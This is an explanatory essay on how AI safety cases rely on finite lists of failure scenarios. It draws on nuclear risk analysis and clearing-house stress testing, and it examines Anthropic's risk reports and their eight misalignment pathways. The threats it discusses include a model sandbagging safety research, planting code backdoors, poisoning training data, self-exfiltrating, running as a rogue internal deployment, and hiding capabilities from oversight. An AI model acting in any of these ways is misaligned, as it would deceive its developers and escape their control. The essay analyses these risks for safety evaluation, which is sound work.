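# AI safety cases built on lists of failure scenarios, and how they miss new kinds of outcome

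## Safety cases and lists of scenarios

An AI safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that an AI system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers wrote safety cases for reactors, oil platforms and railways for decades before AI developers adopted the practice. In many safety cases, old and new, the developer draws up a *scenario list*, a finite set of ways things could go badly wrong. The developer then argues that each one is unlikely or that safeguards would contain it, and concludes that the overall risk is low. This conclusion also depends on the *completeness claim*, the premise that outcomes missing from the list add little risk.

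Specialists have long worried about that premise. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018), a nuclear engineer with more than sixty years in the field, ranked incompleteness first among criticisms of quantitative risk analysis.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A much-cited definition of a safety case comes from a British military standard. It requires an argument that the system is safe enough "for a specific application in a specific operating environment" (quoted in Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). A safety case for a chatbot that answers questions therefore does not carry over to the same AI model running a company's servers.

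The *claim* is what the developer wants a reviewer to accept, for instance that the system will not cause a catastrophe. The *evidence* includes test results, design documents and operating records. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting a large claim into smaller ones. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set a strict standard that the larger claim must be true if all the smaller ones are.

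A bare list fails this test. Suppose a developer shows that none of ten failures will cause a catastrophe. An eleventh failure might still cause one. Bloomfield and Rushby would have the developer add the missing premise as a separate claim, that the smaller claims together cover all of the larger one, and defend it like any other. They also want reviewers to write down their doubts as *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might be false or might not follow from its evidence. A finished case must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For an argument built on a list, the obvious defeater is "something else could happen", which is hard to refute because it doesn't specify a failure that anyone could test.

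### From reactors to AI models

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. Regulators began to set goals instead of detailed design rules and left operators to show how they had met them, because they thought the people who run a complicated plant understand it best. Other British industries followed after their own disasters, as Habli and colleagues recount: railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988, offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

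The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 pointed out that a safety case can become mere paperwork. There is little hard evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, though most practitioners believe that they do.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to an earlier stage, when engineers are supposed to check that the requirements deal with all the hazards. They cite the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the flight-control software MCAS, where the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. If this is right, engineers are much better at controlling the hazards they have listed than at listing every hazard.

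Safety cases reached frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, in about 2024. That year the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research programme, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what one might look like. The objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills a thousand or more people below one in ten million per year. The sketch supports this with an *inability argument*, which holds that the AI model cannot cause the harm because it fails tasks that the harm would require. The developer picks a set of dangerous capabilities and tests for each. Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness. The completeness claim rests on a risk identification report and on the experts who chose which capabilities to test.

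Safety engineers have objected to how AI developers use safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that developers tend to justify a finished system at release, whereas an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design. They add that nobody has settled which hazards a frontier AI safety case should cover. The problem remains in their own worked example, which supports the claim that a system will not lead to catastrophic impact by examining two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction and deceptive behaviour by the AI model. They mean it as a simple case study, but it gives no support for the step from these two hazards to all catastrophes.

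The first full attempt on a real system had the same form. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) describes how he and his colleagues at Anthropic spent about six months assessing whether the company's model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage human efforts in ways that lead to catastrophe. They worked from nine representative "pathways", Anthropic's term for the routes by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. They kept revising the nine until they felt reasonably confident that ruling them out would rule out sabotage risk more broadly. Bowman acknowledges that this claim of completeness rests on judgment. Anthropic called the document a risk report because "safety case" suggests a rigour that AI safety has not reached.

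### Why a clearing house has the same problem

A *central counterparty* (CCP) is a clearing house that becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so traders rely on it for payment instead of on each other. If one trader defaults, the CCP still owes the other, and it bears any loss from closing out the defaulter's position at that day's market price. It holds collateral from each trader to cover such losses, along with a shared fund from its *clearing members*, the firms that deal with it directly. It sizes the fund using a list of *stress scenarios*, which are extreme but plausible sets of market moves. An AI developer about to release a model must similarly decide beforehand how much protection is enough, using a finite list of bad outcomes, and other people share the damage if the list is too short. CCPs have done this for much longer and can check their work against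 market prices every day, so their failures are better documented.

### Three ways to bound the whole risk

The standard formal account of risk is itself a list. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, ask what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a set of triplets (s_i, p_i, x_i), where s_i is a scenario, p_i its probability and x_i the damage. Any such list leaves something out, so the total has two parts:

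total risk = listed risk + unlisted risk

*Unlisted risk* is the expected harm from outcomes that no listed scenario covers. Kaplan and Garrick would object to using expected harm, because reducing risk to one number equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They prefer a curve that gives the probability of damage at or above each level. The argument here works with either measure, because the probability at each point on the curve can also be divided into listed and unlisted parts.

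If a developer lists eight scenarios and shows that each has at most a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is at most 8 × 0.1% = 0.8%. This holds whether or not the scenarios are independent, since any overlap only lowers the chance.

The total risk is still unknown, because the eight estimates would be the same whether the unlisted risk was 0.1% or 5%. The total would be at most 0.9% in the first case and at most 5.8% in the second. If the unlisted risk is 5%, more work on the eight scenarios doesn't help much. Cutting each from 0.1% to 0.01% would reduce the listed risk from 0.8% to 0.08%, but the upper limit on the total would only fall from 5.8% to 5.08%. Adding a ninth scenario doesn't lower the total either, but it moves some of the unlisted risk onto the list, where someone can work on it.

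A finite list can bound the whole risk in three ways.

**The list covers every possibility.** In that case the unlisted term is zero. Full coverage can be feasible because each scenario is a category of events. "Pipe break", in Kaplan and Garrick's example, includes breaks of every kind and size. A developer can even get full coverage by logic alone, by dividing harmful acts into those a person directed and those no person directed. But the evidence must then cover everything in each category, and the second category is very broad. Narrower categories are easier to support with evidence, but they make it harder to cover every possibility.

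**Every unlisted outcome is no worse than some listed one.** The list can then omit many outcomes, as long as it includes the worst. Nuclear engineers work this way with "design basis events", such as the heaviest object that might crash into the reactor building or the largest credible tsunami. A plant that withstands the largest wave also withstands smaller ones, so engineers don't have to list those. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a related idea in finance. The approach needs a clear way to rank outcomes by severity. Waves can be ranked by size, but it is much less clear how to rank a corrupted safety experiment against a stolen file. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can easily put together an adequate set of such events for AI, because the events vary along so many dimensions. The approach also limits only how bad an unlisted outcome can be, so unless the system comes through the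 worst listed event unharmed, the developer still needs to know how often unlisted outcomes occur.

The risk from unlisted scenarios has its own bound, and the best such bounds come from physical limits. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a civil reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb because its core does not hold enough fissile material. This rules out every route to a nuclear explosion, including those nobody has thought of. AI developers have few arguments as strong.

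*NUREG-1855*, a guidance document from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recommends a deliberately pessimistic estimate for parts of a plant that analysts know they have left out of a risk model. This is sensible, but it deals with only one part of what the NRC calls completeness uncertainty, because it cannot help with omissions the analysts have not noticed.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 analysis of American reactors, worried about accidents it had left out. Kaplan and Garrick responded by proposing an extra category, "other", for every scenario not already on the list. This makes the list complete by definition, but the new category still needs a probability. They say there is always some evidence for estimating it, since no such scenario has happened yet. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much that evidence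 should change the estimate.

A record without unlisted accidents is weak evidence that the risk of them is low. If unlisted accidents arrive at a rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). An analyst who starts out treating all values of r as equally likely will end up 95% confident that r is below about 3/T. In the example with eight scenarios, the total stays under 1% a year only if unlisted risk is under 0.2%, and showing that with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 uneventful years. An industry with hundreds of similar reactors can accumulate that many reactor-years. For the target of one in ten million in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the figure is thirty million years. An analyst who starts with a more optimistic view of r would need fewer years, but the conclusion would then depend mostly on that starting assumption.

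Kaplan and Garrick note that if an unlisted scenario had happened, analysts would have added it to the list. The count for "other" therefore returns to zero after every surprise, however common surprises are. A better measure is how often analysts have had to add a scenario because of an accident.

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives figures for comparing predicted nuclear accidents with actual ones. The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of an accident that melts the core at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. By 2014 there had been three such accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000. Benjamin and colleagues judge that Fukushima came from a known risk, while Three Mile Island and Chernobyl fell outside the existing analyses. Those two accidents amount to one in 7,500 reactor-years,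 more than twice the rate the study had predicted for all core-melt accidents. The one accident from a known risk is roughly in line with the prediction, so the excess came from risks that were not on the list. However, two accidents are a small sample, and the Reactor Safety Study covered only American reactors.

Benjamin and colleagues also estimate the ratio of total risk to known risk for spacecraft. They put it at about 5 for the Space Shuttle just before the Challenger accident, 10 for the early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, and 3 for the American Atlas. For the Delta rocket it was close to 1, because Delta's engineers had replaced parts that proved unreliable in its predecessor. Multiplying the 0.8% in the example by these ratios would give a total risk between 0.8% and 8%. It is hard to say which rocket a new AI model most resembles, but a higher ratio seems appropriate the less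 the model shares with well-tested predecessors.

Kaplan and Garrick also reply to the critics that incompleteness cannot favour one choice over another, because every option has unlisted risks, including the option of not building the reactor. The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow, because unlisted risks need not be equal in size. The difference between Delta and Soyuz suggests that they can be very unequal.

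### Four changes of outcome structure

All three kinds of bound depend on a description of what can happen. The *outcome space* is every outcome that the argument's risk model allows. The *outcome structure* is how the analyst built that space: which quantities vary, over what range, how they move together, and what rules convert them into losses. If the structure changes, a list that covers the whole outcome space can still miss what happens next.

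Imagine a CCP that clears contracts on two grades of coffee. In its risk model, either price can move by at most $200 a tonne before the CCP can close out a defaulter, and the gap between the two prices can move by at most $50 a tonne. Lee has bought 100 tonnes of grade A. Ortiz has bought 100 tonnes of grade A and sold 100 tonnes of grade B, so a loss on one is mostly offset by a gain on the other. If they default, the CCP's worst modelled losses are $20,000 on Lee and $5,000 on Ortiz.

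*A quantity leaves its assumed range.* The price of Grade A falls by $600 a tonne, and the CCP loses $60,000 on Lee. The equivalent for an AI developer might be a safety case whose evidence comes from hour-long tasks, when customers leave the model running for a week.

*Quantities stop moving together as assumed.* Grade A falls by $150 while grade B rises by $150. Neither move is remarkable alone, but the CCP loses $30,000 on Ortiz, six times the worst loss modelled. Similarly, if two safeguards on an AI system each fail once in a thousand times, and do so independently, both fail together once in a million. If a common cause always makes them fail together, both fail once in a thousand times. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot simply assume independence, even between components built by separate teams.

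*The rules that turn events into losses change.* Both grades fall by $150, and in the CCP's model Ortiz's loss and gain cancel out. Then a court forbids the CCP to offset the loss with the gain, and the CCP loses $15,000 even though every price stayed within its range. Similarly, a coding error by an AI model may take up ten minutes of a reviewer's time while the company reviews the code. If the company stops reviewing it, the same error may shut down a service.

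*Harm comes through a channel the risk model lacks.* Suppose the bank that holds the CCP's cash fails while coffee prices stay flat. No coffee scenario, however extreme, would have captured the loss. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are real examples of this kind of failure. Poor diagnostic equipment in the control room contributed to the Three Mile Island accident, and the Reactor Safety Study had left that factor out of the relevant estimate. Operators at Chernobyl caused the accident by taking wrong actions, a kind of error that risk analyses of the time did not cover. A safety case in which every scenario begins with the release of an AI model would likewise miss harm during the model's development.

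Changes like these also weaken the evidence from uneventful years, because those years passed under the old structure.

### Two ordinary errors

Some surprises have simpler causes, such as *a listed shock that was too small*. Suppose the CCP's stress scenario has grade A falling by $120, and it falls by $180. The risk model allowed for falls of up to $200, so the outcome was already in the outcome space, and somebody chose too mild a scenario. A surprise is of this kind if the existing risk model could have produced the outcome with different numbers, and the fix is to use a larger number in the scenario. The boundary is not perfectly sharp. A fall of $210 is formally out of range, but nobody would need a new theory of coffee prices to deal with it.

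The other is *a false premise*. The CCP believes that a warehouse holds Lee's collateral, but the warehouse is empty. The list of scenarios may have been excellent, and the remedy is to inspect the warehouse. Bowman gives a milder case from Anthropic's assessment, in which a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking turned out to matter for two or three of the nine pathways.

Benjamin and colleagues count unknown and underappreciated risks together, and they class both Shuttle disasters, Challenger and Columbia, as underappreciated. Much of the fivefold gap before Challenger may therefore come from underestimating dangers that engineers could already have named. The reactor accidents are better evidence of how large unlisted risk can be.

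## Anthropic's eight pathways to harm

Bowman and his colleagues relied on judgment when they used nine pathways to represent every kind of sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) turned that judgment into a numbered claim. The report divides the danger from misaligned AI models into eight listed pathways and everything else. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is that everything else adds little to that danger. This is the completeness claim, and the report's overall conclusion depends on it.

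The 186-page report describes the company's position on 15 July 2026. It examines three dangers: misaligned models, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment argument covers Claude Mythos 5 and a model known only as Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. Model 2 is slightly more capable overall.

Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a single computation, not of a whole model. A computation is misaligned if it influences the model's output, or plausibly could, and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave). A computation can meet this definition even if nobody is able to observe it.

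### The list

The eight pathways are:

1. Broad *sandbagging* on safety research, where the model deliberately does worse than it could across many tasks.
2. Targeted undermining of safety research, where the model spoils particular projects.
3. Backdoors in code, which would help future misaligned models.
4. Poisoning the data that will train future models.
5. Self-exfiltration, where the model copies itself out of the company's control and runs on outside computers.
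6. Rogue internal deployment, where a copy keeps running inside Anthropic's systems without permission.
7. Undermining research at other well-resourced AI developers.
8. Undermining decisions within major governments.

A model on one of these pathways might never cause a catastrophe itself, but it would make a later one more likely, for instance by undermining research that could have prevented it. An earlier edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February, prioritized models that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2% to 3%. Anthropic estimated the expected harm at about half that of the catastrophe itself.

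This makes the problem harder than reactor safety in one respect. A melted core is easy to see, but nobody can observe a probability rising from 2% to 3%, and a spoiled safety study may look like any other study. A year without unlisted accidents is therefore even weaker evidence here than it was for reactors.

The list also focuses on AI developers. The first six pathways mostly concern Anthropic's own work, and the seventh concerns its competitors. If a misaligned model damaged an electricity grid while working for a private power company, the harm would not obviously fit any of the eight.

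### How Anthropic divides the total

Anthropic starts from the expected catastrophic harm that misaligned computations in these models would cause, after allowing for whatever its safeguards prevent. It then divides this total into three parts:

total misalignment risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + engineered risk

Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI model introduced on purpose, for example by tampering with training data. Anthropic calls all other misalignment "naturally emerging". Harm from naturally emerging misalignment is covered only if it comes through one of the eight pathways.

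The three parts make up the whole by definition, so the formula cannot leave out any harm from misalignment. But as with Kaplan and Garrick's category "other", somebody still has to estimate the uncovered part. Anthropic rates it low under Claim 7 and rates engineered risk low under Claim 8.

Most of the argument is about covered risk, which Anthropic divides further by kind of misalignment. Misalignment is *known* if the company has reason to think it exists in that form and at that size. Unknown misalignment is *pervasive* if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing ought to reveal it, and *context-dependent* if it would appear in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. Anthropic includes only severe forms of unknown misalignment in the sum, meaning those that could contribute to one of the priority pathways.

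The risk from each kind is then a product of three factors:

risk = P × H × U

P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic's ratings are verbal:

| Kind of misalignment | P: probability | H: harm if it occurs | U: share unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
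| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low when combined with H (Claim 4) | Low when combined with P (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Anthropic assigns a high probability to the known kind of misbehaviour because it has seen this in its models. It judges that the misbehaviour was worrying but not catastrophic, and that it came from models trying to complete the task they were given.

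The formula is valid as an identity if each factor is averaged correctly. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the formula on that condition, and his only doubt is whether anyone can measure the factors. He also points out that the boundary between "very low" and "low" is not defined.

A more serious problem is that the estimates of the factors can be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic thinks P is small partly because it has found no sign of severe hidden misalignment, and it thinks U is small partly because it expects to notice harmful behaviour in time. Both judgments rest on Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on.

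Suppose, with invented numbers, that P is 1% and U is 10% if Claim 1 is true, and that P is 10% and U is 90% if it is false. For the same H, P × U is 0.1% if the claim is true and 9% if it is false. With just a 5% chance that Claim 1 is false, the average is about 0.55%, more than five times the figure when it is true. This is the common-cause problem again, as with two safeguards that always fail together. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acknowledges many other claims would fail along with Claim 1, which in substance concedes the point.

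### What supports Claim 7

In Claim 7, Anthropic openly states the list's missing premise, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. The defence of Claim 7 takes up about two pages, compared with nine for Claim 1 and twelve for Claim 3.

Anthropic's main support for the claim is that it thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and came up with these eight pathways. It adds that for each one it has a strong case that the harm is unlikely, or that it would notice and respond in time. But this second point covers only the eight pathways and puts no limit on the risk from any others. To argue that the remaining risk is small, Anthropic has to infer that a careful search would have missed little.

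The inference has some force, because a good search tends to find the most likely and most harmful pathways first, so each one it misses should be less dangerous than those listed. But the missed pathways could still add up to a large risk. For example, eight listed pathways at 0.1% each would total 0.8%, while fifty missed ones at 0.02% each would total 1%.

Claims 1, 3 and 4 give Anthropic a better argument, because they are largely about whether the models have serious hidden misalignment at all. A model without such misalignment won't take an unlisted pathway any more than a listed one. This argument covers pathways nobody has thought of, as the physical limit on a civil reactor does, but Anthropic's evidence is much weaker.

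Anthropic now relies more on general claims of this kind. In February it spent about ten pages assessing the pathways one by one, but in August it spent only two. Most of the August argument concerned the models' misalignment in general and the safeguards against it. This is an improvement, because an argument that doesn't refer to particular pathways is weakened less if the list omits one.

"Severe" misalignment means misalignment that can contribute to a priority pathway, so evidence that it is unlikely does not strictly apply to a model whose only dangerous tendency would cause harm outside those pathways. Mowshowitz welcomes the definitions but worries that they encourage people to treat the example threats as the only ones that matter. He also objects to the treatment of irreversible harm. In that part of its argument, Anthropic concentrates on pathways 5 and 6, self-exfiltration and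 rogue deployment, and refers back to Claim 7 for support. A gap in the list would therefore also weaken the estimate of the risk that the list does cover.

### The objection from held-out tests

Mowshowitz rejects Claim 7. He thinks the eight pathways are a decent list of things that could go wrong, but not that ruling them out rules out everything else. He argues that dealing with eight known dangers means much only if they were a "held out test set".

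Machine learning engineers test a system on examples they kept out of its training, because good results on examples it has already seen prove little. Anthropic similarly knew its eight pathways when it argued that it had dealt with them, so its success on those eight gives little indication of how it would do on one it had not considered.

Mowshowitz is right about this, and even a fair test with eight pathways would reveal little about the safeguards' overall failure rate. Suppose Anthropic had designed its safeguards without a list, and an outsider had then drawn eight pathways at random from all possible ones. If the safeguards failed against 31% of all pathways, they would still pass all eight trials about 5% of the time, since 0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05. A perfect score would therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 31%.

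In Anthropic's defence, it gave priority to the pathways it considered most dangerous, and safeguards that can handle those may also handle many less dangerous ones. But this reasoning requires that pathways can be ranked by severity, as tsunamis can. An unlisted pathway could be less harmful than self-exfiltration and still get past every safeguard designed to prevent self-exfiltration.

Mowshowitz has a further objection to Claim 8, on engineered misalignment. Anthropic argues that such misalignment would be difficult to introduce undetected and that few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe. He replies that someone with no such motive could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and get a much worse result than they wanted.

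The weak support for Claims 7 and 8 limits the overall rating because the total risk is the sum of three parts and cannot be smaller than any one of them. Anthropic thinks its arguments about covered risk would probably justify "very low", but it settles on "low" to allow for uncertainty. Mowshowitz observes that Claim 8 already rules out a total of "very low", because it rates engineered risk alone as "low". The same is true of uncovered risk. Even perfect evidence about the eight pathways would leave the overall rating at "low" until Anthropic had better arguments about the other two parts.

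### From nine pathways to eight

The list dates from the first assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), which had nine pathways. By February 2026 there were eight. The shorter list does not necessarily cover less, because two pathways could have been merged without leaving anything out.

The August list has the same eight pathways as February's, in the same order. Anthropic replaced "sabotage" with "undermining" in three of them and renamed the overall threat from "Sabotage" to "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". It also made the remainder, the risk from other pathways, more prominent. In February the remainder had about a page after the eighth pathway, headed "Other pathways". In August it became a term in the formula with a numbered claim attached, which at least gives critics a definite statement to challenge.

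The models changed far more than the list did. February's assessment was mainly about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April, and Mowshowitz describes the step between those two models as worth several release cycles. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The list may have stayed the same because it is robust, or because nobody had a strong reason to reconsider it.

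Anthropic's account of the threat gives a reason to reassess that threat regularly. In February it considered serious harm very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical work and people were heavily involved in checking their work. It considered such harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, depending on the models' goals and on monitoring. The same behaviour can therefore become more dangerous as a company hands over more of its work. New kinds of work may also create pathways to harm that did not exist when Anthropic drew up its list.

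Anthropic added no pathways to the list between February and August. In August it raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, although, as Mowshowitz remarks, the structure of the argument does not deal with cybersecurity directly. The incidents changed the rating but not the list, so a stable list is poor evidence that nothing is missing from it.

### Honest mistakes

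Another change between February and August affects what the total includes. In February, Anthropic's example of sabotage was a model that distorts safety research, whether "inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals". Anthropic also named "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" as a possible cause of harm.

The August definition keeps the example of altered research but drops the words about how it might happen. Mowshowitz reports that the threat model now explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes.

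Under the August definitions, unintended harm counts if a misaligned computation caused it and is excluded otherwise. For example, if a model knowingly breaks a rule to finish a job faster and corrupts a safety study as a side effect, that counts as misalignment. If the same model corrupts the study because it misread a file name, that doesn't count, even though the study is equally worthless.

The total includes only harm from misaligned computations, so honest mistakes no longer count as either covered or uncovered risk. Claim 7 could therefore be true even if an honest mistake led to a catastrophe. The exclusion also complicates any comparison of the two ratings, because the threat rated "very low" in February included such mistakes and the one rated "low" in August does not.

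There is a case for treating harm from a model's goals separately from harm from its mistakes. Evidence about a model's goals is little help in estimating how often it misreads a file name, and a single argument covering both might cover neither well. But harm from mistakes then has to be covered elsewhere, and it does not obviously fit under the other two threats in the August report, automated research and weapons.

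The line between honest mistakes and misalignment is also hard to draw in practice. Mowshowitz relays an example from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in which an AI model makes an honest but careless mistake when setting up other AI agents or training a new model, and the resulting agents or model are misaligned. Mowshowitz thinks recent failures at OpenAI show why this matters, because most of the harm he saw there was incidental, including damage to a training process.

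### Outside reviews and revisions

Anthropic has invited outside criticism of these arguments, mainly from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic meant its conclusion to apply also to future models within a specified scope. This is a demanding standard for the list, which must then be complete for models that nobody has built yet.

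METR later reviewed two versions of a separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with access to the unredacted text and other material. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the version of 11 February, and a second review covered the version of 3 March. In both, METR found that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly but that more analysis would help in places. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version.

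The review of the August misalignment argument drew on less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and base it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

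METR had much more access when it examined the chapter on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Access matters especially for Claim 7. Reviewers who have only the report can check its reasoning and suggest pathways from general knowledge, but they would need to see how Anthropic's staff use the models to find pathways that arise from that use.

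Anthropic acknowledges four limitations: models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, they may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. These are all reasons to doubt its estimates of risk from the pathways it covers, but it does not list the possibility that it has missed a pathway.

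In February, Anthropic described its reports as focused on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks", so it does not present them as a survey of every danger. It planned to issue a new report every three to six months, giving it regular chances to correct the list. But revision works best against dangers that give some warning before they become catastrophic, and the August report was already a month out of date when it was published.

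Anthropic's frequent revisions have also led it to state more carefully what its conclusions cover. It published its *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Three days later, it clarified that some passages covered only risks from failures like those it had found in that model, "not all future alignment risks".

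## How central counterparties design scenarios

A CCP has two main layers of protection against a trader who cannot pay. Each trader posts collateral in advance, called *initial margin*. If a defaulter's own collateral doesn't cover the losses, the CCP can draw on the *default fund* (called a guaranty fund at American CCPs), which is money shared by the clearing members. Both layers depend on scenarios, but the default fund's are much more severe.

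### Initial margin and the default fund

CCPs usually set initial margin high enough to cover the loss from closing out a position in at least 99% of cases. CME Group, which runs the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and its clearing house, gives this as the minimum in *Principles for CCP Stress Testing* (2015). The EU's technical standards of 2013 required 99.5% for privately negotiated derivatives and 99% for other products.

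If closing out a position takes a day, a trader's loss should exceed a 99% margin on two or three of the 250 or so trading days in a year. The trader usually pays the excess, so the CCP is exposed only if the trader defaults at the same time. The 99% figure does not limit how large the loss could then be.

The default fund is there for these larger losses. In each stress scenario, the CCP works out how much each member would lose and subtracts the member's collateral, which leaves a shortfall. Barker, Dickinson and colleagues (2016), in *Systemic Risks in CCP Networks*, give a formula for a fund that can survive the failure of any two members:

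fund = max over s, k and l of [S_k(s) + S_l(s) − K], or zero if that is negative

Here S_k(s) is the shortfall of member k in scenario s, k and l are different members, and K is the CCP's own money at stake. This standard is called "cover two". NERA Economic Consulting's *Review of CFTC DCR Stress Testing Programs* (2018) explains that American rules require it only of systemically important derivatives CCPs, while others must be able to survive the failure of their largest member.

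Suppose a CCP has three members and two stress scenarios, with these shortfalls:

| Scenario | Member A | Member B | Member C | Two largest combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices fall | $30m | $10m | $0 | $40m |
| Prices rise | $5m | $25m | $20m | $45m |

If the CCP contributes $5m of its own money, the fund must hold $40m. Adding a hundred milder scenarios would leave the fund at $40m, while adding one with a combined shortfall of $70m would raise it to $65m. Barker and colleagues observe that CCPs define many stress scenarios but comparatively few affect the size of the fund. The number of scenarios is therefore a poor guide to how much protection they give. Because the formula uses the largest shortfall, leaving out a scenario can make the fund too small but never too large.

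### Who pays when a member defaults

The CCP draws on its resources in a fixed order, known as the *default waterfall*:

1. The defaulter's initial margin.
2. The defaulter's contribution to the default fund.
3. The CCP's own contribution.
4. The other members' contributions to the default fund.
5. Assessments, which are further payments the CCP can demand from the surviving members.

Suppose a member defaults with a loss of $100m, having posted $60m of initial margin and paid $10m into the fund. The CCP puts in $5m, and the other members' contributions cover the remaining $25m. CME Group argues that the CCP should pay before the other members do, because this gives it a reason to manage risk carefully.

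If assessments are not enough, the CCP turns to its recovery plan. International guidance from 2014 describes the main tools. The CCP can pay traders with winning positions less than it owes them, or "tear up" contracts by cancelling them at a price it sets. If recovery fails, public authorities may take control. The recovery tools can keep the CCP operating, but they pass the loss to people who did not default. A claim that the CCP would survive is therefore weaker than a claim that everyone would be paid.

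Losses rarely reach the fund that the stress scenarios are meant to size. CME Group reports that initial margin covered the cost of closing out Lehman Brothers, Refco and MF Global, three large firms that collapsed between 2005 and 2011. This is good evidence for initial margin as the first layer, although it comes from a paper defending CCPs' freedom to choose their own scenarios. It is little evidence about the stress scenarios, because the losses never reached the fund.

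### SPAN's sixteen scenarios

In 1988, CME developed Standard Portfolio Analysis of Risk (SPAN), the best-known method of setting initial margin. CME Group says more than 50 exchanges and clearing organisations use it. SPAN handles futures and options. A future is an agreement to trade at a fixed price on a later date. An option gives its buyer the right, but not the duty, to trade at a fixed price called the strike.

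The CCP first chooses a *price scan range* for each product. CME Group's *CME SPAN Methodology Overview* defines this as the largest price move "reasonably likely to occur". The CCP also chooses a range for implied volatility, the size of future price swings that option prices imply. Option prices usually rise with implied volatility, so someone who has sold options can lose money even if the underlying product's price stays the same.

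SPAN then combines moves in price and volatility into sixteen scenarios, which CME Group's *Risk Arrays* lists in full:

| Scenarios | Price move, as a share of the scan range | Volatility | Share of loss counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | None | Up, down | 100% |
| 3–4 | Up 1/3 | Up, down | 100% |
| 5–6 | Down 1/3 | Up, down | 100% |
| 7–8 | Up 2/3 | Up, down | 100% |
| 9–10 | Down 2/3 | Up, down | 100% |
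| 11–12 | Up 3/3 | Up, down | 100% |
| 13–14 | Down 3/3 | Up, down | 100% |
| 15 | Up 3 times the range | No change listed | 30% |
| 16 | Down 3 times the range | No change listed | 30% |

SPAN calculates each contract's gain or loss in every scenario, including the effect of options having less time left to run. For each scenario, it multiplies these figures by the trader's holdings and adds the results across contracts on the same underlying product. The largest total loss is the *scan risk*, the core of the margin requirement. The CCP then adds charges for risks such as prices for different delivery months moving apart, and gives credits for positions in related products that offset each other.

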